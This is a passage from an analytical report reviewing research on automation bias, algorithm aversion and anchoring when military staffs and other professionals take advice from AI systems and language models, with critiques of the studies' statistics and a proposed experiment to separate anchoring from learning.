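The gap between cadets and senior officers could come from age, rank, or experience with equipment that failed to do what the manufacturer promised. Surveying each group once can't separate these explanations. The gap still makes cadets unreliable stand-ins for a division staff, whose planners are mostly captains, majors and lieutenant colonels.

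Miron and colleagues (2025) studied the attitudes of British officers who were senior students at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. According to Lushenko, they found a defined set of considerations, largely similar to those in his own study, that applied to tactical, operational and strategic decisions. This gives some support to his claim that attitudes carry across levels and armies. But both studies measured attitudes, and neither examined what officers do when the advice is wrong.

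Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer do not fill that gap. Lushenko groups their work with studies of public attitudes, and he drew on it for some of the levels of accuracy and oversight he used.

### Aircraft identification with advice

Fatal misidentifications of aircraft have involved both too much trust in automation and too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, point to two accidents in 2003 involving Patriot missile batteries, in which three people died. Automated tracking and identification failed, and established practice favoured the automatic settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian but the crew rejected this.

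Horowitz and Kahn tested the same kind of judgment in a 2022 experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They did five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right. They then did ten more rounds, five easier and five harder, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds per round. In each round, participants answered, saw a recommendation from a "team member", and kept or changed their answer.

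The team member was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The description said either that it had undergone extensive testing and training for these conditions or that testing was still going on. One of the nine experimental conditions included no recommendation. The researchers randomised whether each recommendation was right, so no algorithm was involved, and an adviser described as extensively tested was wrong as often as one described as still being tested.

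People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn measured participants' background in AI by combining familiarity, experience and two quiz questions. Among participants who had an algorithm as adviser, the predicted rate of switching was 20 percent for those with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. On this account, beginners avoid relying on the algorithm, people who know a little rely on it too much, and experts rely on it to a sensible degree.

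The curve is suggestive, but the switch rate counts both good and bad switches. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants got both quiz questions right. A figure in the appendix addresses the question more directly, showing that among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that went the right way rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as background in AI increased.

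Self-confidence also mattered. With advice from an algorithm, participants who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores. Describing the algorithm as tested made little difference to participants with below-average trust in AI, but those with more trust followed the tested algorithm more often.

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that people who identify aircraft for a living had no reason to behave differently. They tested this assumption in their next study and found little support for it.

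### The West Point comparison

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets through a compulsory international relations course, offering bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course total, and 236 completed the task. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey, across the nine countries, who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

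The researchers thought cadets might rely on a machine more than civilians do because the army wants fast decisions and few officers understand AI technically. But they also thought cadets might rely on it less, since cadets expect to use such systems in combat and learn about AI at West Point.

Before receiving any advice, the cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. In the easier rounds with an algorithm as adviser, the cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one on its advice in 3.9 percent of rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. The two groups scored almost the same on a questionnaire about trust in AI (0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public), so the questionnaire would not have predicted this difference in behaviour.

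The public and the cadets did differ on some individual questions. Kahn and colleagues report net agreement, the share who agreed with a statement minus the share who disagreed. Net agreement that AI is on balance more accurate than humans was plus 26.6 points among the public and minus 6.9 among the cadets. The cadets were also more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers, but less likely to call it sinister.

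The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent versus 4.6 percent), and whether the adviser was human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of justified confidence, meaning that the cadets trust a system to the degree that its testing warrants. A record of testing should be informative in real life, but in this experiment the well-tested adviser was wrong half the time, and cadets who paid attention to the description did no better. Cadets can learn to give weight to a description of testing without being able to tell whether it is accurate.

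The paper gives two sets of switching rates and doesn't explain the difference. In its descriptive tables, cadets switch in 14 percent of rounds and the public in 23 percent, but the text and the comparison of conditions use 6.5 and 11.6 percent, about half as much. The ratio between cadets and the public is similar in both sets, so that comparison still holds, but the absolute rates are hard to rely on.

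### How the denominator changes the rate

The paper also gives higher figures for the same mistake. A regression on only the rounds with wrong advice predicts that cadets follow it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. Both pairs of figures are correct because they measure different things.

The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds, or 3.9 percent. But the advice was wrong in only about half the rounds, and counting only those roughly doubles the rate. The paper does not also exclude rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already wrong. In those rounds, wrong advice matched the cadet's answer, so there was nothing to switch to. The rate that matters to a commander is how often wrong advice leads someone to abandon a right answer. The last row below estimates it by assuming that first answers were right as often as in practice.

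| What the errors are divided by | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with an algorithm's advice | 20 ÷ 516 = 3.9% | 143 ÷ 1,592 = 9.0% |
| Rounds in which the advice was wrong (about half) | 20 ÷ 258 = 7.8% | 143 ÷ 796 = 18.0% |
| Rounds in which the advice was wrong and the first answer right (estimate) | 20 ÷ 199 = 10% | 143 ÷ 414 = 35% |

The last row is a rough estimate. The real rounds had a time limit and hidden features, so first answers were probably worse than in the practice rounds. If so, the true rates are even higher. The cadets did better than the public by a factor of two or more on all three denominators. But the headline rate of 3.9 percent is the most favorable of the three, and it does not mean that cadets resist bad advice 96 times in 100.

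The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public did so in 45.1 percent. They conclude that aversion is far more common than bias in both groups and that whatever protects cadets from bias does not reduce aversion.

The text says that the researchers selected rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but the paper's totals seem to include nearly every round with an algorithm's advice, even those in which the two agreed from the start. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four ninths of these came with an algorithm's advice, which makes about 524 rounds. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in about half of them, or 262, however good the cadets were, but the paper counts 516.

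The paper defines following advice as switching to it. If a cadet identifies the aircraft correctly, sees the algorithm confirm it and keeps the answer, the coding appears to count this as rejecting correct advice. On that reading, a cadet who got every aircraft right at first sight would score 50 percent for algorithm aversion, and so would one who ignored the advice. The observed score of 44.4 percent of all rounds is 229 rounds, or nearly nine in ten of the roughly 258 in which the advice was right. It's hard to believe that people refused good advice that often in a task where most of their first answers were right.

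If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, about 199 of the 229 "rejections" were agreement. That leaves about 30 real refusals, against 20 cases of following wrong advice. This rough correction depends heavily on the assumed accuracy, because the 30 is the difference between two estimates. There would be about 10 refusals if 85 percent of the first answers were right, and nearly 50 if 70 percent were right.

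Refusal could still be the more frequent mistake per opportunity, because the cadets had fewer chances to make it. Under the middle assumption, they refused right advice in about 30 of the 59 rounds where they needed it. That would fit a general reluctance to change one's mind, which keeps people from taking bad and good advice alike. But the published gap of 44 percent against 4 does not establish such a reluctance. The finding that cadets and civilians are equally averse relies on the same count. Civilians' first answers were wrong much more often, so their 45 percent would include many more real refusals than the cadets' 44. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. They recorded every first answer, so they could settle the matter by publishing the counts split by whether that answer was right.

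### Did training make the difference?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) gets the result wrong in its headline, since the study did not train anyone. It also makes the smaller error of describing the adviser as a chatbot, when participants saw one sentence naming an aircraft as friendly or enemy.

Kahn and colleagues' comparison cannot show that training caused the difference, because the cadets and the public differ in many other ways. Showing that would require randomly assigning training to some cadets and not others. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and ChatGPT reached a mass audience in between. The cadets were 72 percent male and 59 percent had a background in science or engineering, compared with 43 percent and 36 percent of the public. Most of the public respondents lived outside the United States.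 West Point also selects its students, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison. They argue that recognising a wing shape does not depend on knowing about technology, and they doubt that the average person's understanding of AI changed much in three years. The first argument is reasonable, but the second is harder to accept for university students under 26, who were probably among the earliest users of chatbots. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI, the regression still puts the cadets' odds of error at about 0.4 times those of the public, so skill at spotting aircraft does not fully explain the gap.

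The same regression gives little support to the idea that AI education made the cadets cautious. A participant's background in AI had no detectable effect once the model included West Point membership. If AI courses were the cause, people who knew more about AI should have been more cautious in both groups. The test is not decisive, because the earlier study found a curved relationship and this model tested for a linear one. General military training, selection or taking the task more seriously would explain the cadets' caution about as well.

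The paper's introduction says the cause can't be proved, but its conclusion is less cautious, saying the results suggest that education and training can reduce such biases. Horowitz told Defense One that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", and that the training cadets receive is probably not typical of the military. The idea that training reduces the bias seems a fair hypothesis to test. In the Reserve Officers' Training Corps survey, cadets tolerated inaccurate systems more readily than senior officers did. This suggests that officer training in general does not guarantee caution about machines, though that survey measured attitudes and this paper measured behaviour.

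### Israeli personnel and strike recommendations

The largest experiment with military participants comes from Israel, where the armed forces have used AI to recommend targets in Gaza. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part, using a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* by the security writer Schneier (2026), the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion and no evidence of the automation bias that critics had feared. Aversion was strongest when a strike threatened high collateral damage, and it fell when the system explained its recommendation.

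According to a commenter on Schneier's page who read the full paper, both experiments compared recommendations from an AI with those from human analysts, and the second also showed participants three pieces of source data behind each recommendation. The commenter says that the preference for the human analyst shrank when participants could see that data, and that men, political conservatives and people with more vengeful feelings towards the adversary approved more strikes.

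This study has strengths that the others lack, because its participants belonged to an army at war and its interface resembled something their colleagues had used. Its finding about collateral damage also agrees with Lushenko's finding that American officers reacted more strongly to civilian casualties than to anything else.

If the reader's summary is right, "aversion" here means approving a strike less readily when the recommendation comes from an AI, which is not necessarily a mistake. A proposed strike has no answer key, and an officer who rejects a recommendation that would kill many civilians may be exercising the judgment that the law expects. Rejecting the AI's recommendation counts as algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if it was at least as good as the analyst's. The two recommendations may have been identical by design in the experiment, in which case treating them differently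 would be inconsistent. Even then, more caution towards the AI might be the better of the two responses.

The result also seems to conflict with press reports that Israeli operators approved targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds each. Another commenter on Schneier's page wondered whether people behave differently when they know researchers are watching. That is a fair worry about any survey, and a survey also can't reproduce the pressure of a queue of targets and a waiting superior officer. But Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the error rate depended more on a threshold set by senior officers than on how much individual operators trusted the system.

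### The studies side by side

Researchers measured the attitudes of officers at the American war colleges and the British staff college, the participants closest in rank to the planners on a division staff. They compared individual decisions with a known answer only for cadets and civilians, who received one-word advice about an aeroplane. An experiment in which majors decided whether to brief a model's plan would have very different entries in the right-hand columns of the table.

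| Study | Who took part | System | LLM? | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lushenko | Nearly 100 senior US officers at two war colleges, 2023 | Invented military technologies | No | Rate trust in nine descriptions |
| Lushenko's cadet survey | Nearly 500 US reserve officer cadets, 2023 | Same | No | Same |
| Miron and colleagues | Senior British officers at staff college | AI for decisions at three levels of war | Not specified | Give attitudes |
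| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries, 2022 | Simulated algorithm or human analyst | No | Identify aircraft, then keep or change the answer |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets, 2025, and 702 young adults, 2022 | Same | No | Same |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Replica of a targeting system | Not specified | Judge proposed strikes |

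## Anchoring on the first course of action

Anchoring is staying too close to the first figure or option one is given. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people who start from a number adjust away from it, but usually not far enough. In the river-crossing example, the staff already had its own plan when it asked for the model's in the ninth hour. If an officer had asked in the first hour, the staff would have done its mission analysis with the model's finished two-page plan in front of it.

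Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, point out that even random figures shift later estimates. They separate anchoring from confirmation bias, which is seeking and favouring evidence for a view one already holds. The staff could suffer from both. It might expect the bridge at about 0400 because the model's figure came first, and then use its only patrol to look for signs that the farm road is firm. Martínez and Martínez also note that an anchor can improve judgment, since doctors estimate better when they start from how common a disease is. A first plan based on good river data would help a staff in the same way.

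### Four reasons to keep the southern plan

A staff may end with the plan it saw first for reasons other than anchoring. It may be showing automation bias, in which case it would have dropped the same plan if a captain had written it. It may be satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Satisficing is often sensible when there are only 24 hours to plan. Or the first plan may be better than the alternatives.

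| Explanation | Why the staff keeps the southern plan | What would change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | It came first | Seeing the northern plan first |
| Automation bias | A machine proposed it | Believing that an officer wrote it |
| Satisficing | It was good enough, so the search stopped | Having to work out both plans in full |
| Sound judgment | The evidence favours it | New evidence against it |

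Satisficing, or accepting the first adequate option, is the hardest explanation to tell from anchoring because both favour whatever came first. Once the staff has worked out both plans equally well, an officer who was only saving time has no reason to prefer the earlier one, but an anchored officer still prefers it. A headquarters can't run this check on itself because it sees its options only once, in one order.

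### How a first plan reaches the later steps

A finished plan comes with assumptions. The southern plan assumes a dark night, a slow current and a firm road, so a staff that reads it before mission analysis will probably list those conditions and check some of them. The staff is less likely to ask what the northern site would need, because nothing it has been given prompts the question.

The plan can also affect the criteria for comparing COAs. Suppose the staff scores each site from 1 to 5. The southern plan gets 5 for surprise, 4 for speed and 2 for ease of resupply, and the northern plan gets 2, 3 and 5. With equal weights, the south wins 11 to 10. If resupply counts double, the north wins 15 to 13, and if surprise counts double, the south wins 16 to 12. An officer who has just read two pages about a night crossing with a feint may well give surprise extra weight without noticing why.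 In the staff college trial of mission analysis, an agent proposed the criteria itself.

Then the staff needs a second plan to compare with the first. Officers are familiar with the "throwaway" course of action, an option that exists mainly to make the favourite look good. A northern plan that a tired major writes in forty minutes, after everyone has started working on the southern one, could easily become a throwaway. The staff would then spend most of its wargaming time on the southern plan, which would improve as a result and be the better plan by the time of the briefing. Nobody has followed a real staff through this whole process, so this account is an inference from the order of the steps.

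### The War College game

The closest case is a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, part of a course for officers on theatre army staffs, the army headquarters for whole regions. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team that had Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the start because of what they had learned in earlier games. The team asked it for solutions as soon as the rules allowed, in an early phase of play.

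Donovan's first recommendation looked valid but did not account for limits on resources. The players noticed this flaw about thirty minutes into play. One member still deferred to the system and told the others, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the recommendation anchored the team, delayed necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

The remark is better evidence of automation bias than of anchoring, since the speaker appealed to the plan's source, not to its having come first. The delay fits anchoring, but a team that has spent half an hour on a colonel's bad plan may be just as slow to abandon it. The type of error was also predictable, because checking a plan against resources is largely computation, and *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) lists computation and geospatial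 reasoning among Donovan's critical deficits.

The account covers one team in one game, and Wilcox and Metcalf, who report it, argue against handing staff work to such systems. They report no comparison with a team that planned without Donovan, and they don't say how many players agreed with the one they quote. Their evidence, which they call "anecdotal and experiential", shows that a military team can hold on to a flawed machine plan for a while, but not how often this happens or whether the machine made it worse.

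Their other example is partly evidence against anchoring. On 1 July 2025, students on a basic course for Army strategists used Donovan while drafting a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the system's initial recommendation. But neither they nor Donovan brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this omission to the system's dependence on past patterns, but the facilitator said that student proposals had been leaving Taiwan out ever since it faded from the news. The students were probably already overlooking Taiwan before they used Donovan, and it did not correct the omission.

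### Experiments on the first answer

In the civilian study *First Impressions* (2026), people read AI summaries of user reviews either before or after the reviews. The study reports that summaries, especially negative ones, mattered most when they came first. After people had read the reviews, a summary often didn't change their opinion at all.

Specialists also give weight to a machine's figure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate available. The AI's figure influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier one, and more when time was short. In about 7 percent of cases, an expert gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, but overall accuracy improved.

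Rosbach and colleagues call the AI's influence anchoring, but their own discussion of the weight of advice allows a kinder reading. They note that moving halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is generally rational, and that people usually move only about 30 percent of the way. If the two sets of errors are independent and neither side is biased, the best weight depends on how large the errors are:

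best weight on the advice = (own typical error)² ÷ [(own typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

If a logistics officer's estimate and a model's are each typically off by 10 trucks, they should get equal weight. If the model's is typically off by 20, it should get a weight of 10² ÷ (10² + 20²), or 0.2, and an officer who still moves halfway toward it has moved too far. Whether moving halfway is anchoring therefore depends on how accurate the model is compared with the officer.

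Seeing a model's advice first may help when the advice is good. In the randomised trial *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 doctors diagnose written cases with a customised GPT-4. The 27 doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85 percent. The other 43 scored 75 percent alone and 82 percent after consulting the model. The difference between 85 and 82 could be chance, as the trial was large enough to detect only a gap of about 10 points. On final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

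This result counts against the view that people should always see the machine's answer last. But the model alone averaged 87 percent, so staying close to its answer was a good policy. Everett and colleagues did not deliberately give people wrong first opinions, and a staff needs to know what happens in that case if the model gives them an invented farm road in the first hour.

They also found that the model anchored on the doctors' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it was given the doctor's answers first, and 3 percent of the time when it answered first. The model did this despite instructions to disregard the doctor's view. An officer who pastes the northern plan into a chat and asks for an independent opinion may get his own ideas back.

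The order of documents can have a similar effect. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models that searched for evidence, and changed only whether a document supporting the wrong answer or one supporting the right answer came first. The order shifted the answers of nine models, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, the researchers detected an order effect in only one. A model's first COA may therefore depend on which intelligence report its search lists first.

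### Reviewing a plan before anyone acts on it

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an LLM agent on everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5, wrote a step-by-step plan, which half the participants could edit, and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six tasks began with a good plan and three with a flawed one, and participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result.

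Among those who couldn't edit, the published averages imply that about 87 percent trusted the flawed plans, and about the same share trusted the good ones. Some of the flaws were technical, though, such as a step that combined two actions when the agent could do only one at a time.

Editing did not help people judge the plans. In the study by He and colleagues, 104 of the 121 participants who could edit changed at least one plan, and on average the plans got slightly worse. Scores for the three good plans fell from a perfect 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, depending on the task and group, while one flawed plan improved from 2.0 to about 2.4. The participants were laypeople and none wrote a plan independently, so the result shows poor checking in general, not anchoring specifically. It casts doubt on the idea that a staff can make a model's draft safe simply by revising it.

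People seem to check a plan better when they know what to look for. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks with an LLM's plan and draft to review. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental load. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, and combining the two was no improvement. For the southern plan, the useful question would be what it assumes about the far bank.

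Anchoring may be too small to detect in a working clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a classifier did barely better than guessing at telling the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The researchers also found no significant difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans, and they take this as strong evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. The test could miss a few serious mistakes because it measures systematic differences across many notes.

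### One strategy, 231 times out of 240

Anchoring on a model's first plan matters more if the model is likely to give the same plan again. For his study *Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning*, Matthew Last, a US Army captain at the Naval Postgraduate School, gave eight models the file on the Joint Common Missile, a cancelled weapons programme, and asked each 30 times to choose an acquisition strategy. In 96.3 percent of the 240 runs, the models chose to develop the full capability in a single step, as the cancelled programme had. Of 31 acquisition professionals who had earlier received the same data, 22.6 percent chose that strategy. The rest preferred to develop it in increments, as the successful follow-on programme did.

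Last measured diversity with Shannon entropy, which is zero when every answer is the same and about 1.58 bits when three options are chosen equally often. The professionals scored 1.54 bits. Seven of the eight models scored zero because each gave the same strategy in all 30 runs. Seven models also used the draft baseline for cost and schedule every time, although the file contained an independent estimate. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 took that estimate into account, and it scored 11.5 out of 15 on Last's quality rubric, compared with the human average of 10.3.

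The comparison has weaknesses. Thirty runs of one model on one prompt are not equivalent to thirty independent advisers, so the statistical tests overstate the certainty. The study used one case, and the cancellation of a programme doesn't prove that its strategy was wrong. Some of the professionals may have remembered the outcome. Buying a missile is also slower and better documented than crossing a river, so the results may not apply to tactical decisions.

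Still, the pattern is a problem for a staff that wants a second opinion, because asking the same model again, or a competitor's, would usually have produced the same strategy. The eight models included versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, two of the three model families on GenAI.mil. In war, an enemy with similar models can also ask them what a division would do at that river. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, lists predictable results among the unsolved problems of using AI in planning.

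### Human staffs do this too

Headquarters staffs anchored on early ideas long before they had language models. A staff that hears its commander say early on that he likes the northern site will put less effort into studying the southern one. Some of this is legitimate, since the commander has the authority to narrow the search. But his first idea may rest on a glance at the map, and it is harder for the staff to discard than a model's first suggestion.

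People also hold on to their own first answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which 27 participants had initially disagreed with an AI. The more confident participants were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58 on a five-point confidence scale), even after adjusting for who was right. The sample is small and the analysis was post hoc, but the result suggests that a staff that forms its own view first partly replaces anchoring on the AI's answer with anchoring on its own.

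Models can also produce alternatives quickly. COA-GPT, an experimental system, takes mission information as text or images and returns COAs "within seconds", according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025). A staff that had time for only one serious plan and a token alternative could have five plans to consider. This is probably the best argument for using models early, and Last's results don't refute it, because he asked for one strategy at a time and never for a set of different ones. But five plans that all cross in the south at night would count as a single COA. To get a different one, a staff could ask for a plan that avoids the southern site, in a fresh session that does not contain the northern plan. It is unclear whether officers would then give the results equal attention.

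### Brigades that start from a draft

Some units already begin planning with AI-generated text. Three captains on a brigade staff in the 101st Airborne Division describe for the Modern War Institute how they used AI tools during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. One tool extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order, which helped the staff publish a warning order within an hour. Another drafted the mission analysis, so the operations officer came to the mission analysis briefing "with a working product in hand". The brigade produced three complete orders, each in about 23 hours.

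The captains kept the models out of course of action development. The plans officer built the concepts at the map with the commander and the operations officer, then talked through the chosen scheme for twenty minutes. Half an hour later, a tool had turned the transcript into a draft order. Using the tool only after people have chosen the scheme removes most of the risk of anchoring on a machine's plan.

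Mission analysis is a weaker point in this arrangement. If a tool leaves an implied task off its list, the officers who build COAs from the list may never think of it. The captains report that section chiefs caught wrong unit names, invented control measures and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes, all of which are visible on the page. The account includes no count of missing items, and no second staff worked from the same order by hand to find them.

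*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that most participants in a writing study used AI for a first draft and saw themselves as refining it and keeping control. Many found the drafts disappointing, and some gave up on them early. Rewarding originality changed how participants used the tool, which suggests that a commander who asks for plans that differ may get more from the same software. Beginners may also benefit. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) credits AI with helping novice planners apply doctrine more deeply in a November 2025 wargame at the Command and General Staff College, though it is a favourable account from people who want the college to do more of this.

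### Separating anchoring from learning

An officer who moves towards the first plan may have learned something from it. To tell learning from anchoring, a researcher could prepare two equally good plans for a river crossing, one in the north and one in the south. Experienced planners with no other role in the experiment would rate the plans without knowing who wrote them. Other officers would choose between them side by side, and the researcher would revise the plans until the choices split about evenly. Every staff would then receive both plans in random order, with the same intelligence and equal time for each plan.

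The measure is then simple:

order effect = share choosing the south when it comes first − share choosing the south when it comes second

Everyone has the same information by the end, so learning can't explain a difference in choices. If 70 percent choose the south when it comes first and 30 percent when it comes second, the effect is 40 percentage points.

The experiment would also randomize whether staffs see the first plan before mission analysis or after writing down their own assumptions and criteria. Martínez and Martínez recommend this kind of crossed design, with a judgment recorded before the cue, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the cue changed anyone's mind. If an early plan has the larger effect, the written assumptions and weights should show where it influenced the staff's reasoning. Late in the exercise, a patrol could report that the farm road is soft. Staffs that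 learn from the report should turn away from the south at the same rate whichever plan they saw first. Putting an officer's name on half of the plans would show how much of the effect is automation bias.

The texts should be identical for everyone, since a live model would give each staff a different plan. The researcher should also choose the analysis in advance, since even a simple test can be run in many ways. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists 2,430 reasonable ways to run one simple test of anchoring in language models.

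The main obstacle is the number of staffs needed. Officers in one headquarters influence each other, so each staff counts as a single observation. By the usual formula for comparing two shares, an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 70 to 30 percent requires about 21 staffs for each order, or 42 in all. A gap of 60 to 40 requires nearly 190 in all, and learning whether timing changes the effect requires about four times as many staffs as detecting the effect. A staff college could begin with individual majors, who are easier to find in such numbers, and repeat the test with whole staffs if the majors show an effect worth pursuing.

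## Fluent text, confident tone and explanations

A model's plan can have an advantage over an officer's because it comes first or because it reads well. When people can't check a text directly, they judge it by how it is written, which works fairly well with human authors. An officer who writes two clear pages about a river crossing has usually thought about the crossing, and one who writes that a road will carry tanks has usually looked at a map or asked an engineer. A language model can produce the same pages without anyone having thought about the crossing or checked the road.

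### Four cues that can mislead

Ease of reading, which psychologists call fluency, is a poor guide to an LLM's accuracy because its invented details read as smoothly as true ones. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that LLM training favours common phrasing and smooths over outliers. The one report that describes the ground accurately may be much clumsier than the model's sentence about the farm road.

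Expressed certainty includes words such as "will" and "probably" as well as percentages. A developer can ask the model to state a percentage, but the answer is also generated text. The developer can instead use the probability that the model gave each word as it wrote. If the model writes a word in two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the usual calculation takes their geometric mean, 0.6, and reports an uncertainty of 40 percent. But the calculation reflects only how expected the word was. "Firm" may be a very likely word after "the road is" even though nobody has tested the road. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) note in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that current methods often give high confidence to wrong answers.

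Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that the reasons a model gives for an answer describe why the answer is correct, which is not necessarily why the model produced it. To get convincing explanations for wrong answers, they asked ChatGPT why each wrong answer was correct, and it supplied a paragraph. They found these paragraphs similar to what it wrote when they simply asked the question. A staff choosing between two sites could presumably get convincing reasons for either one.

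In a headquarters, correct doctrinal format is a fourth cue. Officers learn to take a missing paragraph on assumptions as a sign of hurried work, and a complete plan as a sign that somebody went through the planning steps. A model fills in the headings without going through those steps. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence, warns that analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because the text sounds authoritative and its structured arguments mimic human reasoning. The warning is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested whether format alone makes officers accept a bad plan.

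### Hedges and percentages

The obvious remedy for false confidence is to have the model admit doubt, which Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested in 2024. According to Villavicencio and colleagues' summary, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. The two phrases contain the same information, so readers were responding partly to how the doubt was worded.

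Villavicencio and colleagues then asked how finely a system should show its uncertainty. They gave 192 American adults, none in medical jobs, eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with an LLM's answer to each. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and its supporting and opposing arguments, each with its own percentage. The last group saw individual words shaded red according to their uncertainty.

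Shading the words raised agreement with the model from 67 to 73 percent. The diagram left agreement unchanged, but participants who saw it checked the answers less. They followed links in 32 percent of trials and searched the web in 25 percent, compared with 56 and 34 percent in the group with no uncertainty display. One participant who saw the diagram did not verify the answers because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". The single score and the diagram both slightly lowered people's confidence in their own answers. Accuracy ranged from 62 to 66 percent across the four groups, with no significant differences.

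The size of the effect on link-following is uncertain, since the paper's breakdown by right and wrong answers gives rates of only 12 and 20 percent for the diagram group. Villavicencio and colleagues also didn't correct the overconfidence in the models' uncertainty scores, so better scores might have helped. Even so, the result is a warning for anyone designing a planning tool, because an estimate with a percentage beside every assumption looks checked, and a tired officer may treat it that way.

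### What explanations and sources do

Kim and colleagues first had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants accepted it in 9 of them. They then had participants question ChatGPT further, for example by asking for sources or telling it that it was wrong. Participants changed only 3 of 47 answers. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an officer who questions a model as he would question a captain may become more confident without being better informed.

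In the main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. Participants saw answers from a fictional LLM called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were right. Its last two columns are calculated from the experiment's results, and the last assumes that people would treat a better model the same way.

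| What people saw | Theta right | Theta wrong | Model right half the time | Model right 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 | 62.7 |
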